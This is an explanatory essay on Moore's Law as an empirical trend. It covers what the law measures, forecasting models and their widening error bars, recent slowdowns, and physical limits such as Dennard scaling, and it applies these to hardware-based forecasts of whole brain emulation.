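# Moore's Law as an empirical prediction: its limits, the IEEE roadmap, and hardware forecasts for brain emulation

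## What Moore's Law says and why brain emulation arguments use it

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate, which has been about every two years since 1975. Gordon Moore published the first version in 1965, when he ran research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, and he co-founded Intel three years later. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, named it in the 1970s. Despite the name, it is a pattern in one industry's output and has no physical principle behind it.

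People outside that industry mostly use it to forecast. One of the more ambitious forecasts is that if computers keep improving at the historical rate, a machine fast enough to run a working model of a human brain will be affordable by a certain date. Whether Moore's Law supports such a date depends on what Moore counted, and the phrase now covers at least four different quantities.

### Transistors, chips and nodes

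A transistor is an electrical switch. In the type used in modern chips, current runs from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain) through a strip of silicon called the channel. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. The voltage on the gate controls whether the channel conducts. Computers use these two states to represent 1 and 0, and do all their logic with them.

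The switch can shrink because it only has to signal yes or no. In *The End of Moore's Law*, Brooks compares it to a pile of sand on a table. If all that matters is whether there is a pile, half as much sand will do, and then half of that. A fuel tank can't shrink this way because half the tank holds half the fuel.

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a whole circuit formed on one piece of silicon. Manufacturers make chips by a process similar to printing, in which they project patterned light onto a thin silicon disc, called a wafer, and use gases to deposit or etch away material, layer by layer. They then cut the wafer into chips. Printing a circuit takes about as long with a thousand components as with ten, so extra components are nearly free until defects start to ruin too many chips. Engineers can also fit twice as many components into the same area by shrinking the width and length of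 each by only 29%.

Gate pitch, which engineers call contacted poly pitch (CPP), is the smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring gates. It limits how closely transistors can sit in a row. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "2 nm". The lithography specialist Chris Mack writes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that engineers named nodes after generations of memory chips in the 1980s, and after the shrinking features of the transistors by the early 1990s. Today a name like "2 nm" no longer gives the size of any part of the chip.

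### Five data points

In 1965 the main customers for integrated circuits were NASA and the US military, and many engineers expected chips to stay an expensive niche product. Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a short article for the trade magazine *Electronics*, that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics.

Moore's argument is based on a U-shaped curve of cost per component against the number of components on a chip. The cost per component is high on a chip with few components because they don't make full use of the package and silicon. Adding components lowers the cost until the chip becomes so complex that defects spoil a large share of the output, and then the cost rises again. In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost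 per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level.

He then plotted the growth in component count as five points on a scale where steady doubling appears as a straight line. For decades nobody outside Fairchild seems to have known which devices the points stood for, until Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore’s Law Artifacts*, used a handwritten note of Moore's to match most of them to Fairchild products. EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices* lists the component counts as 1 in 1959, 7 in 1962, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965, with a chip of about 18 components as the best candidate for 1963. The 1959 device was a single transistor rather than an integrated circuit, and the 1965 device was still in development when Moore drew the graph.

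Still, going from 7 to 58 components in three years is almost exactly three doublings. Moore rounded the 1965 figure to about 64 and extended the line for ten more years:

$$64 \times 2^{10} = 65{,}536$$

Moore's famous forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 doesn't quite agree with the rest of his article. As Microprocessor Report (2004) pointed out, ten doublings from his other starting figure of 50 give 51,200, and five give 1,600 for 1970 instead of 1,000. The mismatch matters little for a trend based on five data points, though it shows how loosely Moore meant it. He had a better reason for confidence than the trend line, because 65,000 components of the size Fairchild could already print would fit into a quarter of a square inch. The forecast therefore required no new physics and, in his view, no fundamental research.

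### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, Moore (1975) returned to the forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* and broke the growth into three factors. Between 1959 and 1975, the area of the largest chips grew about 20-fold, and finer lines raised density about 32-fold. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, so reaching roughly 64,000 components takes a further factor of about 100. Moore credited that factor to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant eliminating unused space between components.

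The newest memory design, the charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its elements side by side with almost no wasted space, so Moore expected cleverer design to contribute at most another factor of four. The trend would then have to depend on larger chips and finer lines alone. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is one doubling every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the pace might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

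Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* disputes this accounting. The 1975 chip at the end of Moore's curve was a CCD memory with 16,384 bits, which Moore's own graph places near 32,000 components, but the decomposition needs 64,000. The cleverness factor is whatever growth remains unexplained if the 1965 forecast is assumed to have come true. With 32,000 components, it would be 50. Moore later conceded, at a museum event transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005), that the first decade had nine doublings where he had predicted ten. Being off by a factor of two on a thousandfold increase is very good forecasting, but the chip was poor evidence for the trend. CCD memories made random errors, which engineers traced to faint radioactivity in the packaging, and Intel soon dropped them. The slowdown that Moore had expected around 1980 therefore began almost at once. He estimated that the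 doubling time after that was closer to 21 months than 24.

The revision also changed what Moore was measuring, which few people noticed. In 1965 he was tracking the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was tracking the most complex chip on the market, so the version with the two-year doubling time, which nearly everyone now quotes, does not take cost into account. Mollick (2006) reads the first version as a claim about economics and the second as a claim about technology, and regards Moore's Law as a succession of different laws under one name.

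### Where "18 months" came from

Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, told an audience of circuit engineers: "I never said 18 months. I said one year and two years." He blamed the 18-month figure on Dave House, a colleague at Intel. At the 2005 event, House explained that transistor counts didn't help sell microprocessors, so Intel's marketing used performance instead. Performance doubled about every 18 months because chips were getting faster as well as gaining transistors, and customers then took 18 months to be the doubling time for transistor counts. A year earlier, Microprocessor Report had suggested that people split the difference between 12 and 24 months, but House had first-hand knowledge and Moore agreed with him at the event.

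The choice of doubling time looks like a quibble until one compounds it. Starting from 50 transistors in 1965, Microprocessor Report worked out what an economical chip should have held in 2004:

| Doubling time | Transistors predicted for 2004 |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 37 million |

Intel's Pentium 4 of that year had 125 million transistors, and the Itanium 2 model with the most transistors, an expensive chip, had 592 million. For an ordinary processor, then, the prediction based on two-year doubling was too low by a factor of about three, and the one based on 18-month doubling was too high by a factor of 26.

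### Four quantities under one name

The mix-up between transistors and performance is one case of a wider problem. People use "Moore's Law" for all of these:

1. Components per chip, which is what Moore plotted.
2. Density, or components per unit of chip area.
3. Cost per component.
4. Computing per dollar, also known as price-performance: the calculating speed that a given sum of money buys.

They are related, which is why they are so easy to swap, but each step from one to the next brings in something new.

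The number of transistors on a chip depends on the chip's size as well as its transistor density. In Moore's 1975 figures, larger chips alone account for a 20-fold increase in components. The two measures are often treated as the same, as when Fortune (2024) described the number of transistors on a chip as "basically transistor density". Mollick measured density directly for memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months.

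Doubling density halves the cost of a component only if the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant. For decades it roughly did, and Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's Law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". But IEEE Spectrum reported in 2015 that over the previous decade the cost per unit area had risen about 10% a year, while the area per transistor had shrunk about 25% a year. At those rates, density doubles every 2.4 years, but the cost of a transistor takes 3.6 years to halve.

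The last step is the loosest, because transistor count alone does not determine speed. Mollick notes that Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and a 1991 version ran 41 million with the same number of transistors. The count can also rise without a matching rise in speed. Tuomi's example is Intel's Celeron, which went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months of 1998 because Intel had moved some memory onto the chip, but its calculating speed did not double. For a long time, transistor count and speed still rose together, largely because of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors also ran faster without using more power per unit of area. Moore estimated that processor performance doubled about every 20 months from 1971 to 2003. Price adds another step, since a buyer pays for a complete machine, with memory, wiring and cooling,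 plus whatever margin the seller can get.

Moore stated the first of the four, and in 1965 he added a five-year forecast of the third. Brain emulation forecasts need the fourth.

### The hardware argument for brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the basic idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In principle, this requires knowing how to copy the parts of the brain that matter, but not how the brain produces thought.

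That feature makes it tempting to forecast emulation from hardware. If emulation is copying, it appears to depend on computing capacity, which follows a trend that can be projected forward. *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008), an announcement from the technology think tank IEET, described emulation as seemingly achievable "by extrapolations of current technology". The entry *Moore's law* on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI, calls the trend "crucial for the possibility of whole brain emulation".

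In its bare form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Emulating a human brain requires a computer that performs $C$ operations per second.
2. One dollar buys $P_0$ operations per second in the starting year $t_0$, and this amount grows at a steady yearly rate $r$.
3. Therefore a project with $B$ dollars to spend on hardware can afford the emulation in year $t$, when $B \times P_0 \times (1+r)^{t-t_0}$ reaches $C$.

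Solving for the date gives

$$t = t_0 + \frac{\log\left(C / (B P_0)\right)}{\log(1+r)}$$

If a project's budget now buys a thousandth of the computing speed it needs, the project has to wait for about ten doublings. That takes 20 years if computing per dollar doubles every two years ($r$ of about 41%), 15 years if it doubles every 18 months, and 10 years if it doubles every year, as Moore originally predicted. Using the wrong version of Moore's Law can therefore shift the forecast by a decade.

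Moore's Law bears only on the second premise. It is indirect evidence about $r$, because the computing per dollar that a given count of components provides depends on density, cost and speed. The first premise is a question for neuroscience and has much weaker support. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes hardware requirements as still "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation must include. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives estimates for a human brain that range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). The value of $C$ also usually covers only the running of a finished emulation. Fitting the model to experimental data beforehand can take a great deal of additional computing, which the 2025 report sets aside.

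Even if both premises are true, they support only a conclusion about the price of a computer. Sandberg's recipe for emulation also requires a scan of a brain and a good model of what the scanned tissue does, and the formula doesn't predict when either will be available. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, therefore treats computing as one input among several, alongside funding, scanning technology and progress in neuroscience. In his simulation, the technology that causes the most delay varies from case to case. So $t$ is at best the earliest date for a given budget, and emulation could come much later or never.

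## How the trend is projected forward and why nothing guarantees it

### From a straight line to a date

To get a date out of Moore's Law, forecasters plot the logarithm of the quantity against the year, as Moore did in 1965, and fit a straight line. If the line climbs by $b$ powers of ten a year, the quantity grows tenfold every $1/b$ years. That is the decade time, $D$, and the doubling time is about 30% of it. Getting from the present level $C_0$ to a target $C$ takes one decade time for every power of ten between them:

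$$t = t_0 + D \log_{10}\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

The hardware argument for brain emulation uses this formula in different notation, where $C_0$ is the computing speed that a project's budget buys today and $D$ is $1/\log_{10}(1+r)$.

According to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, a microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. The count grew by a factor of 25 million, or 7.4 powers of ten, in 50 years. On average, it grew tenfold every 6.76 years and doubled every 2.03 years. A trillion transistors is about 1.24 powers of ten above the 2021 figure, so if this trend continues, a chip should reach it a little over eight years later, in 2029.

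This shortcut uses only the two endpoints. A regression uses every year in between and so depends less on one unusual chip at either end, but it can still get $D$ slightly wrong. The date then moves by the error in $D$ multiplied by the number of powers of ten still to go:

| Increase needed | Years if doubling takes 2.0 years | Years if it takes 2.2 years | Years if it takes 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
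| Tenfold | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Thousandfold | 19.9 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
| Millionfold | 39.9 | 43.8 | 49.8 |
| Billionfold | 59.8 | 65.8 | 74.7 |

With a doubling time of two years, a 10% error in that figure shifts the predicted date of a tenfold increase by eight months and of a millionfold increase by four years. The error looks larger in a forecast of how far the technology will have come by a given date. After 40 years, doubling every two years gives an increase by a factor of about a million, while doubling every two and a half years gives a factor of 65,536, about one-sixteenth as much.

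All of this assumes that the true $D$ is constant. If the rate changes, fitting the old data more carefully won't help. How often rates change is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by studying one technology.

### Moore's Law against its rivals

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, studied 62 technologies, from transistors and memory chips to aluminium, industrial chemicals and beer. For each one, they had the inflation-adjusted unit cost and the amount produced annually for 10 to 39 consecutive years. They included every technology for which they could find such data.

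Moore's Law in this setting means that the cost of something falls by a constant percentage each year. Its oldest rival comes from Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936, from the costs of building aircraft, that cost depends on how many units the industry has ever made. People usually explain Wright's law as learning by doing. Nagy and colleagues tested these two and four others, where $y$ is the unit cost, $t$ the year, $q$ the production in one year and $x$ the total production so far:

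| Law | What drives the cost down | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | $y = Be^{-mt}$ |
| Wright | Total production so far | $y = Bx^{-w}$ |
| Wright, lagged | Total production up to a year earlier | As above |
| Goddard | Production per year (economies of scale) | $y = Bq^{-s}$ |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Both measures of production | $y = Bq^{-s}x^{-w}$ |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production so far | $y = Be^{-mt}x^{-w}$ |

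They tested the laws by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each law to the data up to that year only, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for each following year. They scored each forecast by the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual cost, so predicting twice the true cost is as bad as predicting half of it.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short range. At long range, the combined law of Sinclair and his co-authors did worse, and so did Moore's, to a smaller extent. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Formulas flexible enough to fit noise usually forecast poorly. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

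Under every law, forecasts got steadily worse the further ahead they reached. The square root of the error grew by about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew at an accelerating pace. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from rooftop solar panels. They predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

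It is odd that a law about time and a law about production should forecast equally well. The economist Devendra Sahal had suggested the reason in 1979. If total production also grows exponentially, as $x = Ae^{gt}$, then time and the logarithm of production rise in lockstep, and one can substitute one for the other:

$$y = Be^{-mt} \quad\text{and}\quad t = \frac{\ln(x/A)}{g} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y \propto x^{-m/g}$$

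That is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured $w$ was close to $m/g$ across the 62 technologies.

The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Solar panels got about 10% cheaper each year while production doubled about every three years, so costs fell by about a quarter with each doubling. If production began to double only every six years, costs would fall about 5% a year under Wright's law and still 10% under Moore's law. The 62 series contain too few such changes to show which law is right. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

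This result is a problem for projecting Moore's Law decades ahead, because time may have seemed a good predictor of chip costs only because the chip market kept growing exponentially. If so, the formula for $t$ relies on an unstated forecast of demand.

### Why the error bars widen

In real industries, setbacks seem to persist. If a new process arrives two years late, the process after it usually starts from that later date. An ordinary regression instead assumes that each year's deviation from the trend line is independent of the others, so after a bad year it predicts that the next year's cost will fall back to the line.

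Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore treated Moore's Law as a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is now the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change (negative for a technology that gets cheaper) and $n_t$ is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes and projects it $\tau$ years ahead. The mean squared error of the forecast, measured in units of the yearly noise, is

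$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from misestimating the drift, an error that repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data ($\tau = m$). The second is smaller than the first for shorter forecasts and larger for longer ones.

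Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data per forecast so that they could make many forecasts, 6,391 in all, reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with forecast length as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size. Good years tended to follow good years, and bad years tended to follow bad ones, so the shocks cancelled out less than independent shocks would. When they allowed for this, choosing the strength of the effect to match the errors, the predicted and actual spread agreed well over the whole 20 years.

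Their data include the cost of a transistor over 38 years. It fell by an average of 39% a year, with a yearly noise of 0.24 in the logarithm. Putting those figures into their corrected formula gives the following 95% ranges:

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | Possible error, either way | The same error expressed in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | Factor of 4.5 | 3 |
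| 10 | 150-fold | Factor of 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | Factor of 37 | 7 |
| 40 | 490 million-fold | Factor of 400 | 12 |

The last row goes well beyond anything Farmer and Lafond tested. Still, a dozen years either way is a useful lower bound on the margin of error for a 40-year forecast that gives a single year.

Moore's Law's reputation for regularity is partly justified, because transistors improved more steadily than expected for a technology improving so fast. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, and by the average relationship in the data, a product improving as fast as the transistor should have had yearly noise of about 0.40. Memory chips, with noise of 0.38, were close to the level expected for their rate of improvement.

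The test makes forecasting look slightly easier than it is, though. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, among them crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting partway through those records couldn't have known which to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress at the longer horizons tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

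### What kept the line straight

Statistics like these show how steady a trend has been, but they don't explain it. In 1975, Moore explained the early years of the trend as the result of larger chips, finer lines and cleverer design.

The number of components on a chip had doubled every year because the separate contributions of larger chips, finer lines and cleverer design happened to add up to that rate. Moore revised his forecast by asking what could stop each one. He saw nothing fundamental in the kinds of defects that ruined chips, so chips could keep growing as long as reducing defects was worth the effort. Lines were about 5 micrometres wide, and experimental devices already worked at less than one. He saw no basic obstacle down to that size and expected electron beams or X-rays to print the finer patterns if light could not. Only the gains from cleverer design were running out, which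 extrapolating the total would have missed.

A second explanation is that companies used the trend as a target. Brooks describes how this worked for memory chips, where each generation held four times as many bits as the last. Quadrupling gave manufacturers time to recover the cost of a factory before the next step, and it doubled the number of memory cells along each side of the chip, which kept the layout balanced. When 16,384-bit chips were on the market, every manufacturer knew roughly when customers would expect chips with four times as many bits. Engineers designing new computers needed samples well before that date, so a company that was late risked missing a whole generation of machines, while one that was much too early had higher costs.

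Customers planned around the trend too. A computer maker could decide two years ahead how much memory to fit on a board, how fast the processor would run and how large the disk would be, even though other companies made most of these parts. Every supplier therefore had reason to think the others would keep to the schedule. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article about DNA sequencing, notes that the chip industry planned its research and development cycles by Moore's Law. The industry later wrote the schedule down in joint roadmaps.

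The schedule also discouraged unconventional computer designs. Brooks cites the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, which both grew out of work at MIT, and a Japanese government project to build computers around logical inference. Conventional machines improved so quickly that they overtook all three. Designers learned to stay with conventional computers, which must have helped to keep money flowing into the chips those computers used.

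In this sense Moore's Law was partly self-fulfilling. That explains the timing, and perhaps why the transistor's cost followed a smoother trend than its speed of improvement would suggest, but not why engineers were able to meet the target. If aircraft makers had agreed to double the speed of airliners every two years, the agreement would have collapsed within a decade.

Hitting the target also took more and more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity used in many models of economic growth:

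$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

To estimate the number of researchers, they divide what companies spend on semiconductor research by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so spending on laboratories and equipment is also counted as researchers. For the growth rate, they use the doubling of chip density every two years, which they treat as constant. They find that maintaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier draft, gives the decline as about 6.8% a year. At that rate, an 18-fold fall takes a little over 40 years.

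An 18-fold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. Suppose the industry held its research effort constant from a point when doubling takes two years. By a rough calculation, the next doubling would still take about two years, but the tenth would take seven, and all ten together would take about 40 years instead of 20.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the same research, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, while the first added only one times that density, so it is hardly surprising that the next one takes more people. The comment also questions why constant exponential growth should be considered normal, with any extra effort counted as a decline.

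This is a fair point about economics, but it should not reassure a forecaster, because projecting Moore's Law means assuming the same constant exponential growth that the commenter finds odd. Someone still has to fund the growing research effort, however it is described. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, presents the chip figures alongside evidence from other fields where further improvement has also required growing research effort.

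### A regularity that can stop

Unlike a law of nature, Moore's Law depends on research budgets, on customers who want denser chips enough to pay for them, and on engineers finding a way to make the next generation. If any of these falls short, the doubling time gets longer.

An analysis in MIT Technology Review, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), makes the same distinction between physical laws and regularities in engineered systems. It also lists several other "laws" of computing that have weakened, including those for magnetic storage and the capacity of optical fibre. The physical limits are still remote, and for computing speed the analysis puts them roughly 35 powers of ten above current technology. That doesn't guarantee that anybody will find an affordable way to use the remaining room for improvement.

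Hard disks should worry forecasters most. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of hard disks fell by about 44% a year, faster than the cost of transistors. Kryder's law, the rule that the storage density of disks doubled roughly every year, held for decades. According to the MIT Technology Review analysis, that growth has now "slowed to a crawl".

The same thing happened to DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and one of the main products covered by Moore's Law. According to figures from the market research company IC Insights, reported in Design & Reuse's *Transistor Count Trends Continue to Track with Moore's Law*, the number of transistors on a DRAM chip grew about 45% a year until the early 2000s, and then about 20% a year. The decade time in the projection formula therefore rose from 6.2 years to 12.6. Someone who had fitted a line to 30 years of excellent data would have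 expected a thousandfold increase in about 19 years, but at the new rate it would take about 38.

Moore's Law has outlasted several of the technologies behind it, which is the best reply to the argument that technological limits will soon end it. A single technology usually follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid improvement, then a plateau as it approaches its limits. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as a series of overlapping S-curves, with a new one rising as the old one flattens. If that is right, the fact that today's transistor is near its limit is weak evidence that the trend will end, since people could have said the same about its predecessors.

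*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) measured the number of transistors per unit area on Intel's processors from 1959 to 2013 and found six waves of growth. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Growth stalled five times and resumed each time, so a smooth line through the data is an average over these spurts and pauses.

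Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology as a whole has improved faster than exponentially over even longer periods, which suggests that a constant rate is only an approximation over shorter ones. Farmer and Lafond add that sudden changes of trend occur in their data, but have not been large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Six waves out of six is respectable evidence that a seventh will come. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to turn an unbroken run into a probability, puts the chance of one more success after six at 7/8 and of three more in a row at 7/10. But the rule doesn't account for what engineers know about the next technology, or for the fact that Moore's Law is famous because it lasted. Hard disks and DRAM also had long runs of success before their growth slowed.

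Even if the waves continue, a forecast depends on which years it is fitted to. A line fitted only to a six-year spurt in which density grew tenfold gives a doubling time of 1.8 years, while including the three flat years that follow gives 2.7. The waves also make it hard to tell whether the trend has ended, because the first few years of a permanent slowdown look just like another pause.

A successor also has to be ready on time. The S-curve argument fits the past because each new technology began improving before the old one had stalled for long. A ten-year gap would not change the eventual limits of computing, but it would delay every date projected from the old trend by ten years. Brain emulation forecasts that use this argument therefore depend on a replacement for the silicon transistor arriving soon enough to maintain the historical pace, not just arriving eventually.

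### Transistor counts up to 2025

In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026), who studies the energy use and efficiency of computers, concludes that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing". Koomey plotted the number of transistors on CPUs, the main general-purpose processors in most computers, from 1975 to 2025. The chart compares the yearly averages and a regression line for the whole period with a line that doubles every two years.

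The data come from a new public database at MIT. In *MIT processor database just released* (2026), Koomey explains that he and a colleague began collecting CPU data about five years ago, building on earlier collections from Stanford and elsewhere, and later began working with Neil Thompson's group at MIT. The university released the combined database on 17 November 2026. It covers CPUs and graphics processors (GPUs), and MIT plans to extend it to other chips. The direction of the change is public, but neither of Koomey's posts gives a doubling time $D$ for the regression line or for recent years, and a journal commentary on the data is still in review.

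Koomey uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the transistor counts, so a handful of giant chips can't dominate it. It describes a typical CPU, and the largest chips may keep pace while typical ones fall behind. Moore created the same ambiguity in 1975 when he switched from the most economical chip to the most complex one. The doubling time of 2.03 years from Our World in Data doesn't rule out a slowdown either, because it covers the half-century to 2021 and could hide a change in the last few years.

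Public data have also become less complete. Rupp's 2018 update, *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, found that transistor counts were still following the exponential trend, but noted that Intel no longer published them for its processors. The highest count in his data was 19 billion, for AMD's Epyc server processor. A trend line through published counts increasingly reflects the companies that choose to publish.

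The only fitted rate that runs to 2026 comes from a much weaker source. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis on an anonymous website, uses Wikipedia's table of microprocessors from 1970 onwards. It gives a doubling time of 2.12 years, with a 95% interval from 2.05 to 2.20. Splitting the data at the median year gives doubling times of 2.08 years for the earlier chips and 2.44 years for the later ones, but the difference is not statistically significant. The later chips also scatter far more widely around their fitted line, plausibly because, as the website suggests, the word "microprocessor" now covers everything from small phone chips to huge server processors.

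The lack of significance is weak evidence that the trend has held, because a slowdown of this size is hard to detect. If transistor counts varied from year to year as much as Farmer and Lafond found transistor costs to vary, it would take almost 60 years of data to distinguish a doubling time of 2.44 years from one of exactly two. The narrow interval around 2.12 years is also misleading, because it measures only how well one constant rate fits the past. It leaves out future shocks and the possibility that the rate has changed. If future doublings take 2.44 years each, the decade time is 8.1 years instead of 6.6, and a millionfold increase takes about nine years longer than the usual version of Moore's Law implies.

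## What stops transistors from shrinking

Transistor counts can't yet show whether the recent slowdown is temporary or permanent, but the engineering gives better clues. Since the early 2000s, chipmakers have faced a series of obstacles and overcome most of them. The number of components kept rising, but smaller transistors stopped bringing the other benefits they used to, beginning with speed.

### Heat

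A transistor gives off a little heat each time it switches, but packing twice as many into the same area doesn't have to double the heat. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed this at IBM in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Their rule, now known as Dennard scaling, divides the voltage and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by the same factor $k$.

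The electric field is voltage over distance, so it stays the same. Electrons then move at the same speed through a channel that is $k$ times shorter. The gate and the channel form a capacitor, whose capacitance $C$ is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by $k^2$ and the thickness by $k$, so $C$ falls by $k$. The current $I$ also falls by $k$. Switching time is proportional to $CV/I$, which becomes

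$$\frac{(C/k)(V/k)}{I/k} = \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{CV}{I}$$

The transistor is therefore $k$ times faster. Its power, $VI$, and its area both fall by a factor of $k^2$, so power per unit area doesn't change. Doubling the density takes a $k$ of about 1.41, so each doubling should also have made the transistors about 41% faster without making the chip harder to cool.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with $k = 5$ by building a transistor with a 1-micrometre channel and a 20-nanometre insulator and comparing it with one that had a 5-micrometre channel and a 100-nanometre insulator. After they rescaled the axes by five, the two sets of measured curves nearly matched, although electrons moved about 10% less freely in the smaller device.

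All of this depends on lowering the voltage. The energy of one switch is proportional to $CV^2$, and power per unit area is that energy multiplied by the clock speed and the density. If the voltage stays fixed while designers keep raising the clock speed, the outcome is very different:

| Quantity | Voltage divided by $k$ | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | $\times k^2$ | $\times k^2$ |
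| Energy per switch | $\div k^3$ | $\div k$ |
| Clock speed | $\times k$ | $\times k$ |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | $\times k^2$ |

In the right-hand column, heat doubles every time density doubles.

The industry never followed the rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. It then fell in proportion to the size of the printed features until the 130 nm generation, when it was about 1.3 volts, and hardly fell after that. Power density had already risen 30-fold, largely because designers were doubling clock speeds every generation, faster than the transistors were improving.

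The voltage got stuck because a transistor doesn't switch off sharply. It has a threshold voltage at which it turns on. Below the threshold some electrons still have enough thermal energy to get through the channel, and their number falls exponentially as the gate voltage falls. How fast it falls depends on temperature and not on the size of the transistor. To cut the current tenfold, the gate voltage has to drop by at least

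$$\frac{k_B T}{q} \ln 10 \approx 26 \text{ mV} \times 2.3 \approx 60 \text{ mV}$$

at room temperature, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $q$ the charge of an electron. A threshold of 300 millivolts thus allows at best a 100,000-fold drop in current between the threshold and zero. Halving it to 150 millivolts would multiply the leakage by about 300. Keeping the threshold where it is while lowering the supply voltage doesn't help much either, because the transistor then has less voltage to spare above the threshold and switches more slowly.

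Dennard and colleagues pointed this out in 1974, about 30 years before it began to matter. They noted that cooling the chip would sharpen the switching, but that anything meant to work at room temperature would still have the problem.

Transistor counts and the speed of a single processor rose together for decades, but clock speeds stopped rising in 2007, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Had they kept growing 41% every two years, the successor to a 3 GHz processor of that year would now run at about 80 GHz. The fastest core of a current MediaTek phone chip reaches 4.4 GHz in bursts, after a good deal of work on managing its heat, according to *ISSCC 2026*, a review of a chip design conference by Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026). Chipmakers have used the extra transistors to add more processors working side by side, which speeds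 up only the tasks that can be split between them.

### Leakage

The limit of 60 millivolts applies when the gate alone controls the channel. In a short channel, the drain is close enough for its voltage to lower the barrier that holds back electrons, so the transistor turns on too early and leaks when it is off. The standard remedy was to thin the insulator, which brings the gate closer to the channel and strengthens its control.

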